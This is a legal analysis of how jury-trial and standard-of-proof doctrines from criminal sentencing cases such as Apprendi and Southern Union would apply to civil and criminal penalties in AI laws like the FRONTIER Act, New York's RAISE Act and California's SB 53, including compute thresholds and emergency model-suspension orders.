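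In March 2026, Keith Pharms filed a petition about the use of acquitted conduct in sentencing. According to his *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026), the government conceded that courts disagree about whether the practice is constitutional. The disagreement comes largely from state courts. Michigan's highest court, for example, held in 2019 that a judge may not base a sentence on conduct for which the jury acquitted the defendant.

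### Restitution, forfeiture and supervised release

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Ellingburg* has reopened the question of whether *Apprendi* requires a jury to find the amount of restitution. *Ellingburg and Restitution's Constitutional Reckoning* (Hagos, 2026) explains that courts had rejected this requirement for two reasons. They regarded restitution as compensation instead of punishment, and they said it has no statutory maximum for a judge to exceed, because the law requires offenders to repay victims' losses in full. The Supreme Court decided only that restitution counts as punishment under the ban on retroactive laws, but that mostly removes the first reason.

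The lack of a statutory maximum for restitution is a weaker argument than it sounds. Under *Blakely*, the maximum is whatever the verdict supports without further findings. Justice Gorsuch has argued that this will usually be zero, because a jury that convicts someone of fraud without deciding the loss hasn't found that anyone is owed anything. He repeated his doubts when the Court declined to hear *Rimlawi*. Federal courts ordered about $13.5 billion in restitution in the 2024 fiscal year. *Outcome Execs Argue High Court Ruling Ends Restitution Bid* (Wood, 2026) reports that former executives of Outcome Health, convicted of a fraud of nearly $1 billion, were already using recent Supreme Court decisions to resist restitution a month after *Ellingburg*.

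The Court has been reluctant to go further in 2026. In March it declined to hear *Burnett v. United States*, and Justice Gorsuch dissented. Burnett's conviction carried a maximum of 120 months. A judge found by a preponderance of the evidence that he had violated the terms of his supervised release, the period of monitoring after prison. Burnett argued that any prison time beyond 120 months required a jury.

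On November 16 the Court also declined to reconsider whether judges can find the facts behind a forfeiture, the seizure of money or property connected to a crime (U.S. Supreme Court, *Martin Mizrahi, Petitioner v. United States*, 2026). A judge had ordered Mizrahi to forfeit more than $4.5 million after a jury convicted him of fraud and money laundering. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limits on government power, had urged the Court to overrule *Libretti v. United States* (1995), which lets judges find those facts. The denial sets no precedent, but it leaves *Libretti* in force. A judge can still order a company to forfeit $20 million in criminal proceeds on a preponderance of the evidence, even where a $20 million fine for the same crime would require a jury to find the gain beyond reasonable doubt.

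## Where does the comparison with sentencing factors break down?

Lawyers on either side of an AI penalty case could borrow an argument from criminal sentencing. Suppose Congress passes the FRONTIER Act and the government sues a developer for $1 million for each day that a required document was missing. The developer could cite *Apprendi* to argue that the government should have to prove the number of days beyond reasonable doubt, because each extra day raises the maximum penalty. The government could respond that judges find ordinary sentencing facts on a preponderance of the evidence, even when the result is extra years in prison, so the same standard should be enough for a financial penalty.

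Both arguments leave out whom the criminal rule covers. *Apprendi* protects people being prosecuted, and the preponderance standard at sentencing applies to people already convicted. The government would probably still win on the standard of proof, but because of civil cases such as *Regan* and *E.M.D. Sales* rather than the sentencing cases.

### A rule for criminal prosecutions

The U.S. Supreme Court has tied *Apprendi* closely to the Sixth Amendment right to a jury in criminal prosecutions. Even in criminal cases, *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012) excluded petty offenses from the rule, and courts presume an offense is petty if it carries six months in jail or less. The reasonable doubt standard is also limited, because *Winship* based it on a right that protects "the accused against conviction". In a civil penalty suit, the developer isn't accused of a crime, and a verdict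 against it isn't a conviction.

The developer's best reply is that under *Apprendi*, courts must ignore labels, so the word "civil" deserves no more respect than "sentencing factor", the label New Jersey gave to racial bias. The Court disregarded that label and looked at what the finding did to the sentence. But New Jersey's label took one fact away from the jury within a criminal prosecution, whereas the civil label determines which procedure governs the whole case. Courts check the civil label separately under *Ward*, by asking whether the penalty is so punitive that it is really criminal. A developer that won on that point would get proof beyond reasonable doubt for everything, including whether it violated the law at all, because American law has no arrangement that applies the civil standard to the violation and the criminal standard to the number of days.

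In *United States v. F/V Repulse* (Nelson, 1982), the master of a fishing boat argued that a penalty for taking a marine mammal required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. A trial court had imposed the penalty under the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Ninth Circuit held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough, because the statute indicated that the penalty was civil.

*Apprendi* gives a criminal defendant both a jury and the reasonable doubt standard, but a civil defendant can have a right to a jury without that standard. Even if a developer convinced a court that *Tull* entitles it to have jurors count the days of a violation, those jurors would still apply the preponderance standard.

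### What a conviction changes

The government's argument has a different gap. When Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the gun law in *McMillan*, it followed *Addington* and weighed the interests on each side and the risk of a mistake. It accepted a preponderance for a finding that could add years to a sentence because the guilty verdict had already greatly reduced the defendant's interest in liberty, and because whether a robber had shown a gun was a simple question that witnesses could answer. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a preponderance satisfied due process, and stressed that the finding mattered only after a conviction beyond reasonable doubt. It added that sentencing judges had traditionally found facts without any prescribed standard of proof.

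Unlike a defendant at sentencing, a developer in a civil case hasn't already been convicted. The government must prove that the law applies, that the developer broke it and for how long, usually in one trial and always by a preponderance of the evidence. The number of operations in a training run can be much harder to establish than whether someone was holding a gun.

A preponderance finding in a civil trial can support a much less certain overall conclusion than one at sentencing, because sentencing follows a conviction. Suppose a jury is 95 percent sure that a defendant committed fraud, and the judge thinks it 55 percent likely that a guilty defendant caused a loss above $10 million. The chance that the defendant is guilty and caused that loss is about 52 percent. Now suppose a civil jury is 60 percent sure that a developer passed 10^26 operations and 60 percent sure that it learned of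 a safety incident in time to report it. Each fact meets the preponderance standard, but if the two are independent, the chance that both are true is only 36 percent. Philosophers of evidence call this the conjunction problem. It affects civil cases of every kind, and courts have tolerated it.

Courts once let judges count days of violation because the defendant had already been convicted. The criminal section of the Clean Water Act sets a fine of $5,000 to $50,000 per day of violation. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal (2001), the appeals court in the prosecution of a company called Chemetco allowed the trial judge to count the days on a preponderance of the evidence. The court thought *Apprendi* didn't apply because the Act set no overall maximum. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (2002), it reasoned that the number of days was to be settled after a violation had been established.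 *Southern Union* later rejected the same result for another environmental law. Even if the older reasoning were still good law for criminal fines, it would not help the government in a civil suit, because no violation would have been proved beyond reasonable doubt first.

The lack of a conviction removes one justification for the ordinary standard of proof, but it doesn't entitle a developer to a higher standard. The government has a better justification, which is that a company stands to lose money rather than liberty.

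### Money and prison

The Supreme Court has refused to let the difference between fines and prison limit *Apprendi*. In *Southern Union*, Justice Sotomayor called criminal fines "penalties inflicted by the sovereign for the commission of offenses", just like prison terms. She pointed out that companies can't go to prison, so fines are the main way that criminal courts punish them. In 2011 federal judges fined 70.6 percent of convicted organizations but only 9 percent of convicted individuals. LG Display was fined $400 million for a single antitrust count, and a drug company was fined $1.195 billion. If *Apprendi* had covered only prison, it would have given companies almost no protection. A civil AI penalty therefore falls outside the rule because it is civil, and would do so even if it were larger than any criminal fine.

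The difference between money and prison matters more to the due process question from *Addington*, which is how much the defendant has to lose if the decision is wrong. A company can recover from a wrongly ordered payment in a way that a person can't recover from ten years in prison, unless the company is a start-up that the payment would bankrupt.

Federal law requires judges to consider the burden a criminal fine would place on the defendant before they impose it, but the FRONTIER Act has no such requirement for its penalties.

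### When the number defines the violation

In his *Southern Union* dissent, Justice Breyer used a bank robbery to explain the traditional difference between an element and a sentencing factor. The jury must find that the robber took something of value, by force or intimidation, in someone's presence, from a bank. Whether the robber brandished a gun, tied up a guard or had accomplices can affect the sentence, but the robbery is a crime without any of those facts.

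Under that test, a compute threshold is an element. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts the 10^26 figure in its definition of a frontier model. That definition is part of the definition of a frontier developer, which is part of the definition of a large frontier developer. The Attorney General can seek a penalty only when a large frontier developer breaks one of the rules, so if the compute figure isn't met, there is no violation, however serious the company's conduct. By contrast, the Pennsylvania law in *McMillan* expressly provided that visible possession of a gun was not an element of any crime.

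The number of users under California's SB 53 is closer to a true sentencing factor because it could affect only the size of the penalty. The comparison is reasonable here, as long as the government first proves the violation.

English criminal law once used a threshold of one shilling to separate petty larceny from grand larceny, and stealing more than that could be punished by death. Jurors sometimes valued goods below a shilling to save the thief's life. A modern jury that objected to a $762 million penalty might similarly find that the compute used was just under 10^26 operations.

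An 1814 treatise on writing criminal charges, which Breyer quoted, distinguished values that only had to reach a certain amount from values that determined the size of the punishment. The penalty for usury, or charging too much interest, was proportional to the sum the lender took, so the prosecutor had to state and prove the exact figure. The 10^26 threshold only has to be reached, so a regulator that alleged 1.2 × 10^26 operations and proved 1.1 × 10^26 should still win. SB 1047, the California bill that capped penalties at a percentage of the cost of compute, was more like the usury law, since every dollar of that cost affected the maximum.

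Days of violation are harder to classify. Breyer, dissenting in Southern Union, thought that days were not an element because the statute made them relevant only "upon conviction" and did not make each day a separate offense, as Congress had done in some other laws. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, does say that each day of a continuing violation "constitutes a separate violation". Even the three dissenting justices might therefore have treated the days as elements under it.

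In a civil case, the government proves elements by a preponderance of the evidence, as it does sentencing factors, so calling a fact an element doesn't raise the standard of proof. But it does make it harder to limit the effect of an error. A sentencing judge who is unsure whether a fraud cost $3 million or $10 million can choose a sentence in between, while a jury that is unsure whether a training run passed 10^26 operations has to decide that the law applied or that it didn't.

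### Who has to prove it

Civil and criminal law also differ over who can be made to carry the burden of proof. Murder in Maine once carried a mandatory life sentence. A defendant could reduce the crime to manslaughter, punishable by anything from a fine to 20 years in prison, by proving he had acted in the heat of passion after a sudden provocation. The U.S. Supreme Court held this unconstitutional in *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) because Maine presumed malice, which left defendants to disprove part of the crime. Once a defendant properly raised the issue, prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had not acted in the heat of passion.

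Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court let New York do something very similar. New York defined murder as an intentional killing, with no mention of malice. A defendant who had killed intentionally could reduce the crime to manslaughter by proving by a preponderance of the evidence that he was under extreme emotional disturbance. The Court allowed this because prosecutors still had to prove every element in New York's definition of murder. But it also said that a legislature can't declare someone presumptively guilty. *McMillan* repeated this limit and cited as an example a 1916 decision against a law that presumed a sugar refiner was part of a monopoly because of the price it paid for sugar.

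Under these cases, a legislature could probably write a rebuttable presumption into a civil law that anyone who runs a cluster of a certain size for a certain time has passed 10^26 operations, provided the cluster is large enough to make the presumption reasonable. *E.M.D. Sales* shows that it is ordinary for a company to carry a burden of proof in civil litigation.

If training above 10^26 operations without registering were a crime, *Mullaney* would be an obstacle to the same presumption. Under *Patterson*, Congress might be able to avoid this by defining the crime as running a cluster of that size without registering, and letting the developer prove as a defense that the run stayed below 10^26. The practical effect would be nearly identical, but the case would depend on how Congress had worded the statute.

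Shifting the burden of proof also matters much more in criminal cases than in civil ones. If reasonable doubt means roughly 95 percent, prosecutors who bear the burden lose when the fact is less than 95 percent likely. A defendant who must disprove the fact by a preponderance loses once it is 50 percent likely, so the shift changes the result in every case between those two figures. In a civil case the regulator already wins at 51 percent, so the shift changes the result only in a tie. *Mullaney* therefore protects criminal defendants from a large change, while a developer with decent evidence loses little if the burden shifts in a civil case.

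Shifting the burden of proof can still decide a civil case in which neither side has much evidence. If a developer has deleted its logs and the regulator has only a newspaper report about a large data center, the side with the burden will probably lose. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to keep its records.

The RAISE Act creates a similar but smaller question about who has the burden of proof. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk has the same good-faith exception as SB 53's. In a civil suit, a court could well expect the developer to prove that it qualifies, since the developer knows what it believed and why. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the Commerce Department has the burden of justifying an order to suspend a model, and must give the developer all the information it relied on, although the developer probably knows much more about the model.

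### 762 days, tried twice

All these differences affect the result when the same violation is tried both as a crime and as a civil case. Suppose a developer went 762 days, the period in the Southern Union indictment, without publishing a safety framework required by the FRONTIER Act. At $1 million a day, the maximum penalty is $762 million, compared with $1 million for a single day.

The developer admits that it published nothing, but it disputes when it became a large developer. The bill applies its revenue and spending tests on the first day of each month, looking back over 36 months, so the government has to show that the company met them about 25 times. For the last 200 days, invoices leave no real doubt that the company had spent at least $1 billion. For the 562 days before that, the total depends on how much of the cost of a shared data center counts as AI spending. The jury thinks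 there is a 60 percent chance that the company had already passed the threshold in that earlier period.

In the civil suit the bill provides for, the jury finds a violation on all 762 days, and the judge can impose up to $762 million.

Suppose Congress had made the same failure a crime, with the same $1 million fine for each day. If the jury can find only the last 200 days proved beyond reasonable doubt, the maximum is $200 million. If the judge tells the jurors that a single day is enough to convict and never asks how many days they found, the maximum could fall to $1 million, as Southern Union argued in its own case.

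The amount the developer pays may differ by less. Southern Union's $6 million fine was about 16 percent of the maximum that the trial judge had calculated, and the same share of $762 million is about $120 million. A judge could also impose that amount after a criminal verdict that covered 200 days, though the judge might choose a smaller fine because the maximum would be smaller. The judge could not impose it after a verdict that covered one day.

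In this example, the civil label raises the maximum by $562 million for the same conduct and the same evidence. One defense of the label is that a criminal conviction publicly condemns the company as well as fining it, and similar charges against its executives could put them in prison.

This defense works better for whether there was a violation than for the number of days. Once a company has lost on the violation, extra days add only money in either kind of case. The FRONTIER Act's penalties for disobeying an emergency order can produce odd results. The civil penalty is up to $10 million for each day. The criminal penalty for a willful violation is a fine of up to $1 million, with up to ten years in prison for individuals, and the rule that counts each day separately does not apply to it. If a company ignored an order for 30 days, the government could seek $300 million in civil penalties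 by proving its case on a preponderance of the evidence. If it prosecuted instead, it would have to prove willfulness beyond reasonable doubt, and a court might treat the 30 days as one violation with a $1 million fine. Other federal laws might allow a larger criminal fine, but on the bill's own figures the company would pay far less after a conviction.

Courts could treat days consistently by raising the civil standard or, as Breyer wanted, lowering the criminal one. Neither seems likely soon. The gap between the two cases in this example is partly a product of the last 25 years, though. In 2001 a court still counted Chemetco's days on a preponderance of the evidence, even though Chemetco was a criminal defendant.

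### Earlier violations in New York

*Apprendi* doesn't govern AI penalties, but the reasons behind it and its exceptions can help courts read the statutes. New York's RAISE Act, for example, raises the maximum penalty from $1 million to $3 million for a "subsequent" violation, but the text doesn't require an earlier court judgment. Suppose the Attorney General sues a developer over four violations at once. The total maximum is $10 million if the three later ones count as subsequent, but $4 million if a violation is subsequent only after a court has ruled on an earlier one.

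*Apprendi*'s exception for prior convictions rests partly on the defendant's earlier chance to contest the charge. The same reasoning would support reading "subsequent" as "after a judgment". A developer that settled an earlier case without admitting anything would then have a good argument that its next violation still counts as its first. The Attorney General could answer that "subsequent" ordinarily means later in time, and that the legislature could easily have mentioned a judgment if it had wanted to. The Attorney General's reading seems more natural, but the penalty amounts would still let a judge treat four simultaneous violations leniently.

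The exception for prior convictions is also narrow, as *Erlinger* showed, and an earlier judgment under the RAISE Act would likewise establish less than it seems to. It might settle that a particular model took more than 10^26 operations to train, but not that the company was still a large developer, because that depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier civil judgment is also weaker evidence of a violation than a conviction, since a jury could have reached it while thinking the violation only 55 percent likely. A maximum penalty of $3 million makes this weaker evidence tolerable for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

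### Facts that dominate the penalty

Rehnquist's warning in *McMillan* against letting a sentencing factor become the tail that wags the dog is useful to people who write penalty laws, though courts haven't made it a rule for civil cases. He contrasted Pennsylvania's gun law with two harsher ones. In Maine, a disputed fact could decide between a nominal fine and life in prison. In Colorado, a judge could turn a 10-year maximum for a sexual offense into a possible life term by finding the offender dangerous, based on a psychiatrist's report and without an ordinary hearing. The Supreme Court had required Colorado to let such offenders hear the evidence and question witnesses.

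Legislators can check for a similar imbalance by comparing the maximum penalty with and without the disputed fact.

| Law or bill | Disputed fact | Maximum without it | Maximum with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | An earlier violation | $1 million | $3 million | 3 times |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | The violation can't be cured | $12,000 | $200,000 | About 17 times |
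| California AI Transparency Act | 762 days instead of one | $5,000 | $3.81 million | 762 times |
| FRONTIER Act | 762 days instead of one | $1 million | $762 million | 762 times |

A large ratio is a reason to check the total penalty and, if that is also large, to ask whether the fact deserves stronger proof or a cap. California's daily penalty grows proportionally as fast as the federal one, but after more than two years it is still about half of 1 percent of the federal maximum. The number of days under the FRONTIER Act produces both a large ratio and a large total.

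### Notice of the maximum

*Southern Union* also relied on an old rule about indictments that has little to do with how sure a jury must be. The majority quoted Joel Prentiss Bishop's 1872 treatise, which said that an indictment must include every fact that "enters into the punishment". A defendant who knows the facts that set the maximum penalty can work out how much is at risk before deciding whether to contest the charge.

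An AI developer needs the same information, and a court could require the government to provide it without changing the standard of proof. The complaint could state the number and dates of the alleged violations, whether the government seeks a higher penalty for a repeat violation, and which stages of training it counted toward 10^26 operations. Without the dates, a company might believe it is defending a $1 million case and learn only when the parties argue over the penalty that the government wants $762 million. By then it would have lost the chance to preserve chip records and invoices from the early months.

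The government told the Court in *Southern Union* that some of the facts behind a fine may be unknown until the trial is over. This objection is stronger in a compute case, because the developer has the logs and the government may have to estimate the violation's dates without them. But the government could allege a range, such as a violation lasting between 200 and 762 days, and narrow it after seeing the records.

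## When would an AI threshold have to be proved beyond reasonable doubt?

Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an AI threshold was crossed if a legislature made crossing it part of a crime. The AI laws of California, New York and Texas rely on civil penalties instead. If a state made it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without publishing a safety plan, the compute figure would be an element of the offense, and a juror with a reasonable doubt that training exceeded it would have to vote to acquit.

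The jury decides every element of a crime, even one that calls for judgment more than measurement. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), a case about false statements on federal housing loan documents, the trial judge told jurors that the statements were "material", meaning capable of influencing the agency. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the jury should have decided this.

Under existing law, a compute figure may also be most likely to reach a criminal jury through a charge of lying to a federal agency. Suppose officials ask how much compute a model took, an executive answers 0.9 × 10^26, and prosecutors believe the true figure was 1.2 × 10^26. They would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the answer was false and material, and that the executive knew it was false. The case could fail because of poor logs. Even with perfect logs, it could fail if the executive left out fine-tuning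 because they honestly believed the question didn't cover it.

### Numbers in existing crimes

Export law already has a computing threshold with criminal penalties. Companies need a license to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department identifies those chips partly by their "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. One of the limits is 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. Anyone who willfully exports an H100 without a required license faces up to 20 years in prison, and the jury must find beyond reasonable doubt that the rules covered the chip. The department could instead seek a civil penalty for the same shipment, which requires only a preponderance of the evidence and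 no proof of willfulness.

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities in a case called Operation Gatekeeper. Prosecutors said that Hsu and others had used falsified shipping papers to export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A guilty plea admits the elements of the crime, so no jury had to consider the chips' performance. Performance would probably have been the easiest element to prove at trial, since Nvidia publishes the specifications and the H100 scores more than three times the limit. Lau and colleagues report that the Trump administration agreed that same month to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but a later change of policy doesn't excuse an earlier export without a license.

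In January 2025, the Commerce Department published a regulation that would have required licenses to export the weights of certain closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The department announced in May, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. If it had, prosecutors charging someone with willfully exporting such weights without a license would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the model's training reached 10^26 operations, probably using the developer's own logs.

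The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, has a harm threshold. Deliberately damaging a computer without authorization usually carries up to one year in prison, but the maximum rises to 10 years if victims lose at least $5,000 within a year or another listed harm occurs, such as damage to 10 or more computers. Because the loss raises the maximum sentence, *Apprendi* requires the jury to find it.

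Even a loss of a few thousand dollars can be hard to calculate. Nicholas Middleton, a former employee of an internet provider, broke into its computers and deleted databases. Prosecutors multiplied the hours that staff spent on repairs by hourly rates based on their salaries, added the cost of a consultant and new software, and reached $10,092. Middleton argued that the company would have paid those salaries anyway, but the Ninth Circuit disagreed and upheld his conviction in *United States v. Middleton* (2000). The law then made a loss of at least $5,000 part of the definition of damage, so the jurors would have had to acquit if they had reasonably doubted slightly more than half of the total. An AI crime that depended on 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage would raise similar disputes about what to count.

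An agency can't always settle such a question in advance. Doni Pulungan was convicted of trying to send 100 rifle scopes to Indonesia. The export rules covered scopes made to military specifications, and the government relied on an official's unpublished determination that this model qualified. In *United States v. Pulungan* (2009), the Seventh Circuit refused to treat the determination as conclusive and reversed the conviction. The FRONTIER Act would give an official's determination a much larger role.

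### An order to suspend a model

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives bill imposes a criminal penalty for disobeying an emergency order, not for passing 10^26 operations or failing to publish a safety framework. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an order suspending or restricting the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk of harm on the scale used in California's SB 53, such as more than 50 deaths.

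| Step | Who decides | What the decision requires |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional order | Secretary of Commerce | A preliminary determination that the risk exists |
| Hearing, if the developer asks for one | The Secretary, who can have a hearing officer conduct it | "Adequate evidence" supporting the order |
| Final order | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding of the risk, with no stated standard of proof |
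| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, D.C. | The order stands unless it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful |
| Civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day | Probably a jury on liability and a judge on the amount | A violation that is more likely than not |
| Crime, with up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine | A jury | A willful violation, proved beyond reasonable doubt |

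The Secretary can issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, and without advance notice if the danger is too close. Suppose the Secretary serves one on March 1. It takes effect at once, and the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If the developer waits until the last day, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless a final order replaces it, and the Secretary can't repeat it without materially different facts. A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding. The developer could challenge a final order in court, but filing the lawsuit wouldn't suspend it.

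The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence", but federal contracting rules use the same phrase and define it as enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. An agency can suspend a contractor on adequate evidence, but it needs a preponderance of the evidence to exclude the contractor for a longer period. If a court borrowed that definition, the Secretary could suspend a model without finding that the danger was more likely than not real.

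A low standard makes sense for a short suspension. If leaving a dangerous model running is nine times as bad as wrongly suspending a safe one, suspension minimizes expected harm once the model is more than 10 percent likely to be dangerous. But an executive who disobeyed the suspension order could later go to prison. A jury would have to find the disobedience proved beyond reasonable doubt, but nobody would have to find the danger more than, say, 40 percent likely. The government would answer that the crime is disobeying the order. People can go to prison for breaking a quarantine order even if they weren't infected.

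Congress could also rely on financial penalties alone. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, with a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Can the defendant challenge the order?

Under section 8, nobody can reexamine the validity of a final order "in an action under subsection (m)". Subsection (m) sets out the civil penalty, the Attorney General's power to bring a civil action, and the crime, so it is unclear whether the bar applies only to the civil suit or also to a criminal trial.

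The text slightly favors the narrow reading. Subsection (m) uses "action" only for the Attorney General's civil suit, and lawyers usually call a criminal case a prosecution. Section 8 also requires reports to Congress on each "action or proceeding" under several subsections, including (m), which implies that some proceedings aren't actions. In other laws, Congress has mentioned criminal cases explicitly when it wanted to address them. The Clean Air Act once barred review of certain rules "in civil or criminal proceedings for enforcement", and an old deportation law quoted in a Justice Department filing expressly let defendants contest some orders in a criminal proceeding.

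Supporters of the broad reading could point out that the paragraph containing the bar is headed "Enforcement proceedings" and that the crime appears in the subsection headed "Enforcement". They could add that Congress assigned review of these orders to one court and is unlikely to have wanted trial judges elsewhere to second-guess that court. The July summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan notes that willful violations are criminal but doesn't address the question.

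Neither the broad nor the narrow reading makes the risk an element that prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose an executive keeps a model running despite the Secretary's order and wants to show at trial that the Secretary's staff misread a safety test. On the broad reading, the judge would exclude the evidence, and the jury would never consider whether the risk existed. On the narrow reading, the executive could ask the judge to throw out the charge because the order was invalid. But judges usually decide whether an agency's order is lawful, and the judge would probably ask only whether the Secretary had acted arbitrarily.

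The strongest precedent for the broad reading is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944). Congress had created a wartime office to fix prices and a special court to review its rules. Anyone who objected to a rule had 60 days to protest to the price administrator and could then go to the special court, which could set the rule aside only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or capricious. Several meat wholesalers ignored this procedure, sold beef above the maximum price and were prosecuted. The trial judge excluded their evidence that the price would have forced them to sell at a loss.

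The Court upheld their convictions. It read the statute as barring the defense even in criminal trials, though the text didn't mention them, and held that Congress could let one body decide whether a rule was valid and another decide whether someone had broken it. The jury had to decide whether the wholesalers had willfully disobeyed the rule. Justice Roberts, dissenting, called the special court's review "a solemn farce", because the administrator's discretion was so wide that almost nobody could show an abuse of it. The complaint had failed in 28 of the 31 decided cases he found.

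The price law was worded much more broadly than section 8, since it barred every other federal and state court from considering whether a price rule was valid. *Yakus* also depended on the defendants' failure to use the review procedure. The Court left open whether someone could be convicted while diligently seeking review, and a developer could easily be in that position if its lawsuit was pending in Washington while the order remained in force. Two years later, in *Estep v. United States* (1946), the Court let a man who had gone through the whole draft procedure argue at his criminal trial that his draft board had acted beyond its jurisdiction, although the statute made the board's decisions final. A developer that had gone through the hearing and court review could make a similar argument if its model had never passed 10^26 operations.

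In *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the defendant even though the statute explicitly barred challenges to emission standards in criminal cases. Prosecutors accused a Detroit demolition company of breaking the "National Emission Standard for Asbestos", which required wrecking crews to follow certain procedures but set no limit on emissions. The government argued that the company couldn't dispute at trial whether the rule was an emission standard. Justice Rehnquist wrote that Congress had not let the agency create an emission standard just by calling a rule one. The government had to prove that the company had broken a real emission standard, and the Court resolved the doubt about the statute's meaning in the defendant's favor.

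*Adamo* helps a developer who disputes the wording, because a court could resolve the ambiguity over "action" in the same way. It helps less with the compute figure, because the trial judge there could ask only whether the rule was an emission standard "on its face", not whether the agency's record supported it. An emergency order that described its target as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would pass that test even if the count was wrong.

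The developer could reply that a general rule about asbestos still leaves the trial court to decide whether a particular building contained any. An order that names one model settles both the rule and its application to that model, so barring all challenges would take away a factual defense that the demolition company had kept. Because the Secretary has power only over frontier models, a court might require prosecutors to prove the compute figure. This is the best argument for requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt of a threshold in the FRONTIER Act, but it goes further than *Adamo* did.

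Justice Powell joined the majority in *Adamo* but doubted that *Yakus* would apply outside wartime. He worried especially about small contractors who would never see a new rule in the Federal Register and had only 30 days to challenge it. That concern doesn't apply to a large AI company that receives an order addressed to it. Powell also thought that environmental protection, however important, didn't justify the same shortcuts as wartime mobilization. The government would presumably argue that an imminent risk of mass death is closer to a wartime emergency.

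The U.S. Supreme Court set a constitutional limit on such shortcuts in *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987). Two Mexican citizens were charged with returning to the United States after deportation. Flaws in their group deportation hearing had effectively denied them the chance for court review, so the Court held, five to four, that prosecutors couldn't use the deportation orders to prove the crime. Due process requires "some meaningful review" of an agency's decision if it will play a critical role in a later criminal punishment.

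Congress responded by letting defendants contest a deportation order if they can show that they used the available administrative remedies, that the proceedings improperly deprived them of judicial review, and that the order was fundamentally unfair. A government lawyer listed these requirements at the argument in the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Palomar-Santiago* (2021). Another provision denied this route to people deported through a fast-track procedure. In *United States v. Gonzalez-Fierro* (2020), the Tenth Circuit held that provision unconstitutional under *Mendoza-Lopez*, but the defendant still lost because he couldn't show that his removal had been fundamentally unfair.

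Section 8 probably satisfies *Mendoza-Lopez* for final orders, because a developer can go to court promptly. It is weaker for provisional orders, which have the least evidence behind them and would be the hardest to challenge. No court could review one until the Secretary issued a final order, and afterward only the court in Washington could do so. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court could ever decide whether the evidence had supported it, yet ignoring it on day 20 would still be a crime.

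The bill preserves constitutional claims against section 8 and the Secretary's powers, so an executive prosecuted in this situation could rely on *Mendoza-Lopez*. That argument should succeed if the trial court had no power to consider the order's validity. Congress could avoid the problem by allowing invalidity as a defense in any prosecution over a provisional order. After *Yakus*, it amended the price law so that defendants could ask the trial court for permission to challenge a rule in the special court, and a similar amendment would work here.

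Prosecutors could also avoid the dispute. Section 8 requires the court in Washington to issue an injunction if someone has violated an emergency order or is about to. Anyone who then kept the model running would be in contempt of court. *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) upheld contempt convictions of civil rights marchers, including Martin Luther King Jr. Under that ruling, people who disobey an injunction generally can't defend themselves by arguing that it was invalid.

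### What the defendant must have known

Section 8 makes only willful violations a crime. In most federal criminal law, willfulness means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but not necessarily which law it broke. An executive who had never heard of the order would therefore be innocent. It is less clear whether the executive must also have known that the model had passed 10^26 operations.

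In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police had found a rifle modified to fire automatically. Possessing an unregistered machine gun carried up to 10 years in prison, and Harold Staples said the rifle had never fired automatically for him. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that made it a machine gun. Many Americans lawfully own ordinary rifles, and the Court doubted that Congress meant to imprison people who didn't know the facts that made their conduct illegal.

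*Rehaif v. United States* (2019) extended this to a fact about the defendant. A foreign student lost his right to be in the country when his university dismissed him, and he later fired guns at a shooting range. The government had to prove he knew both that he had a gun and that he belonged to a group barred from having one. The Court started from a presumption that each element separating innocent from wrongful conduct requires a guilty state of mind.

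If a state made it a crime to train a model above 10^26 operations without a safety plan, these cases would support requiring proof that the defendant knew about the compute. Training a smaller model without a plan would be legal, so the amount of compute would make the conduct criminal. An executive who approved a budget for 3 × 10^26 operations would have trouble denying knowledge, while an engineer who worked on one stage of a run that ended at 1.05 × 10^26 might honestly not know. Under the 2025 export rule, a thief who sent stolen weights abroad could have had a similar defense.

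An emergency order warns its recipient, so an executive who deliberately ignores one isn't like a gun owner who misunderstood a rifle. Prosecutors would probably need to prove only that the executive knew about the order and chose to violate it. An executive who thought the order invalid because the model had used only 0.9 × 10^26 operations would have a weak defense. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court let a tax defendant argue that he had misunderstood the law, but not that he had understood it and thought it unconstitutional. Miscounting compute is a mistake of fact, which is somewhat more sympathetic, but the executive would still have known that the order applied on its face.

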